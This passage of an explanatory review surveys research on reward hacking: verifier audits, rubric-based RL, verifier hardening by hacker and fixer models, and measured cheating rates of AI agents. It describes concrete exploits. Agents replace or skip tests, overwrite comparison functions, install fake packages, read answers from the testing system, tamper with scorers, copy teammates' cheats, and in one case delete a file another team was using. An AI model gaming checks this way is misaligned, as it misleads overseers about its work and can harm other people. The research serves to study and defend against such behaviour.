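The term containing q is never negative and, other things being equal, grows with the hacked share, so hacks tend to reinforce themselves. The other term can offset it if learning to give correct responses instead of rejected ones also makes hacks less likely.

In a simple simulation, correctness rose along with the reward when hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start. When they made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Checks that remove most hacks before training starts may therefore help more than the same checks added later.

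Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the training record, including regularization such as a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without risking a loss of correct responses. Auditing some accepted responses provides the missing information. Their method adjusts each training step to make the audited hacks less likely without changing how fast total acceptance grows. Any fall in hacks then comes with an equal rise in correct responses.

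They tested this on a half-billion-parameter language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

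The lowest audit rate tested was a quarter of the responses the verifier accepted. Having people audit that share would be far too expensive in a large training run. If the verifier accepted ten million responses, people would have to make 2.5 million judgements. The result shows that partial audits can work, but developers can keep up only if a much smaller share is enough.

### Training with a better verifier

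A more accurate verifier can reduce exploitation by more than the difference in accuracy suggests. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A language-model verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models from different companies judged the same answers against the same rubrics, but their judgements were not used in training.

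The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Subject and verifier | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
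|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the strong verifier wrongly credited about half as many medical criteria as the weak one and just over a quarter as many science criteria. During training, it gave about a seventh as many credits that the whole panel rejected. A verifier with fewer gaps accepts fewer bad answers and also leaves fewer errors for training to amplify. This supports the optimistic view that checking can keep up with the optimizer, although the evidence comes from a single pair of verifiers.

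HealthBench, a separate medical test, confirmed the damage. The model trained with the weak verifier reached its best score after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical experiment on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. At both sizes, as at the original size, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Gao and colleagues had also found that policy size made little difference to overoptimization. Within these ranges, a larger policy didn't need a better check, but all these models were far smaller than the leading ones.

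Improving the verifier didn't change the kinds of mistakes it made. For both verifiers, the credits that the panel rejected were split fairly evenly among answers that met only part of a criterion, answers into which the verifier read something that wasn't there, and answers that were merely on the right topic. Combining the two verifiers might therefore remove less exploitation than their error rates suggest.

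A strong verifier also can't catch what the rubric leaves out. Judges who used the rubrics preferred answers from the model trained with the strong verifier, but judges who rated without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes this kind of loss, which would take more or better criteria to fix.

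Developers can detect some of these problems without adding more judges. Mahmoud and colleagues had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. The difference shrank as the panel's scores improved, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak verifier's own reward gave no such signal, because it kept rising to the end or almost to the end. The method relies on the model's understanding of the rubric, so it can't be expected to reveal qualities that the rubric omits.

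### Predicting which errors training will exploit

If developers could identify exploitable verifiers before training, they could focus on repairing those. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested whether this is possible on a task where a program can compute the true reward. Fixed rules decide whether to allow an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool it requests and its level of authorization. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find exactly which features determine each decision. A model has to explain a decision by citing the features that determine it. The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of necessary features that the explanation cites.

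The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against the exact verifier and against seven kinds of degraded verifier. Before training, they gave each verifier pairs of prepared explanations and measured its selection error, the chance that it preferred the worse explanation. The table shows some of the results, with two figures where they trained twice. The true reward was 0.731 before training.

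| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact true reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Correct decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| True reward, 5% chance of misreading each feature | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| True reward, 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |

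Citing almost every feature was an obvious way to exploit the verifier that checked only whether the cited features settled the decision. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision. In one run, this verifier's average score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. Under the verifier that rewarded only correct decisions, almost every response soon earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

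If each of ten features has a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of responses will have at least one feature misread. Other errors did little harm because they rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher. Verifiers working from an outdated set of rules, with one rule missing, still produced models with true rewards of 0.875 and 0.840, and a language-model judge produced one with 0.865.

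Selection error predicted the damage well in the first set of experiments, once the researchers allowed for training steps with no signal. For a given selection error, verifiers that overrated explanations on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. An overgenerous verifier reinforces bad behaviour in the policy, while a harsh one mostly wastes good examples.

On a second implementation, overgenerous verifiers again did more damage, but the size of the damage changed a great deal. Training against the verifier that rewarded citing enough features lowered true reward by an average of 0.218 in the original experiments, and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs. In one comparison, a more capable policy exploited the verifier more. A model that started at 0.672 lost almost nothing, but it lost 0.087 after more preliminary training had raised its starting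 level to 0.764.

An audit of this kind can require few resources, because developers run it once on a small set of prepared examples. But it can find only the kinds of exploit that those examples represent. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations among their examples, so their audit could detect a weakness to padding. Developers who hadn't thought of padding could have given the same verifier a much better score.

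In *Gaia2*, an unexpected reward hack got past a verifier that combines several checks. The agent works in simulated phone apps, and the verifier compares every action that changes something with a reference solution. It uses exact matching for things like email addresses and a language-model judge for free text. The hack appeared in search tasks, where the only action to compare is the final message to the user, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the judge. A style check that wasn't specific to any task stopped the hacking.

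### Repairs by weaker models

Much of the work of finding and repairing exploits can be automated. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first measured how common exploits were in tests that give AI agents tasks at a computer's command line. When they told three leading models to pass without doing the work, the models succeeded on 409 of 1,860 tasks. Some tasks had several unrelated exploits. One required a virtual display with three screen sizes, and agents passed by installing fake software packages, running a fake process, or replacing the program that reports the screen sizes.

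Their repair method begins by moving the verifier to a separate workspace and copying over only the files it needs to judge, so that an agent can't edit the tests directly. Then two roles alternate:

- A hacker, which can read the verifier's code, tries to pass the task without completing it.
- A fixer studies each successful exploit and proposes a change to the verifier or to the list of files that reach it.

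The method accepts a repair only if it passes a review, still accepts known legitimate solutions, and lets a fresh solver complete the task honestly. The hacker then attacks the repaired version.

A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, made the repairs for 102 tasks from the Terminal Bench benchmark. Zeng and colleagues then tested the results with stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs. The table gives the success rates of one of them, Claude Opus 5.

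| State of the verifier | Legitimate solutions | Attack without hints | Attack using published exploits | Attack with verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate workspace | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
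| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The final repairs cut the rate of attacks made without hints to about a sixth of its original level while rejecting few legitimate solutions. They also helped against other, stronger models that had access to the verifier's code, lowering GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from 82.4% to 49.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 83.3% to 40.2%. A check can therefore improve against optimizers stronger than the model that repaired it, which supports the optimists' view that checking can keep up.

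The returns diminish quickly, however. Each round after the second removed on average only about 1.5% of the remaining successful attacks when Opus 5 had the verifier's code, and about 3% when it had no hints. If each round had halved the attacks, as an independent check with a 50% pass rate would, almost none would have been left after fifteen rounds.

One task, repairing a scientific software library, shows why progress was slow. Agents could pass by replacing the tests. After the fixer blocked this, the hacker disabled an outside function that the new tests used to compare numbers. The fixer then wrote its own comparison function, and the hacker overwrote it. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. This looks like the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the sequence ended. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts to exploit the final version,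 but succeeded in all three on a version that the fixer had repaired only once, after seeing a collection of attacks on the unrepaired verifier.

The weak hacker had to see the verifier's code to be useful. When it couldn't, Opus 5 with access to the code still succeeded in 91.2% of its attacks on the final version. Removing the safeguards for legitimate solutions lowered the success rate of attacks with the code further, to 57.5%. But the acceptance rate for legitimate solutions also fell, to 71.2%, because the fixer had improved security partly by rejecting good work.

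This approach uses computing power instead of human labels, so developers can expand it much as they expand an optimizer. It still depends on a language-model judge to distinguish exploits from legitimate solutions, and an error shared by the judge and the hacker could go unrepaired. People reviewed the first 49 tasks in which the initial survey had found exploits and agreed that all were exploitable, but such a review doesn't reveal missed exploits. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet trained a model against the repaired verifiers. A policy in training usually can't read the verifier's code, but it can learn from millions of scores, so it could succeed much more often than an attacker without hints.

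### Whether stronger models cheat more

If a stronger optimizer always exploited its checks more, the most capable models would cheat most often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging the results over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and overstepping the agent's boundaries (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

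More capable models don't necessarily cheat more. In the results for December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a line of faster and cheaper models, cheated in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

These rates combine two quantities, the exploits available to a model and its disposition to use them:

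cheating rate = share of runs with an exploit within reach × chance that the model uses it

Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash could each have cheated in 80% of runs. Given their cheating rates, Astra would have used an available exploit 1% of the time and Flash about 79% of the time. A more capable model can probably reach more exploits, but training can make it much less inclined to use them. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they don't separately measure which exploits a model can reach and how inclined it is to use them.

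Changing a model's instructions while keeping the tasks the same comes closer to isolating disposition. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The models cheated by looking up published solutions or by reading the answers from the testing system. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the same exploits were still available.

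Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and stricter wording made four models cheat more. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system. So instructions can move models from one exploit to another, as Yudkowsky expected penalties to do.

Agents' disposition can also get worse quickly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents cheated when they had no earlier work to look at, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Some of this increase could reflect what the agents learned about the exploit. But when Vaid changed only the cheat's label, nearly every agent copied it when it was labelled as accepted, while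 a smaller majority copied it when it was labelled as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no examples to copy (70% compared with 32%).

It isn't enough for developers to reject an exploit if other agents can still see it, because those agents can then use it without searching for it themselves. A group of agents may therefore exploit a rare gap much more often than you would expect from the gap's volume.

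A low cheating rate can partly replace extra checks. A rate of 0.8% instead of 62.8% reduces exploits by a factor of about 79, nearly as much as adding two independent checks that each let 10% of exploits through. This advantage is less secure during training. At a rate of 0.8%, a model would still produce about 8,000 exploits in a million runs, and if the checks accepted them, training would reinforce them and the rate could rise. Developers would then need better checks to preserve the model's initial tendency not to cheat.

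Measured rates of cheating may also be too low. Britain's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in records of its own tests, and treats the results as lower limits because the model can miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often.
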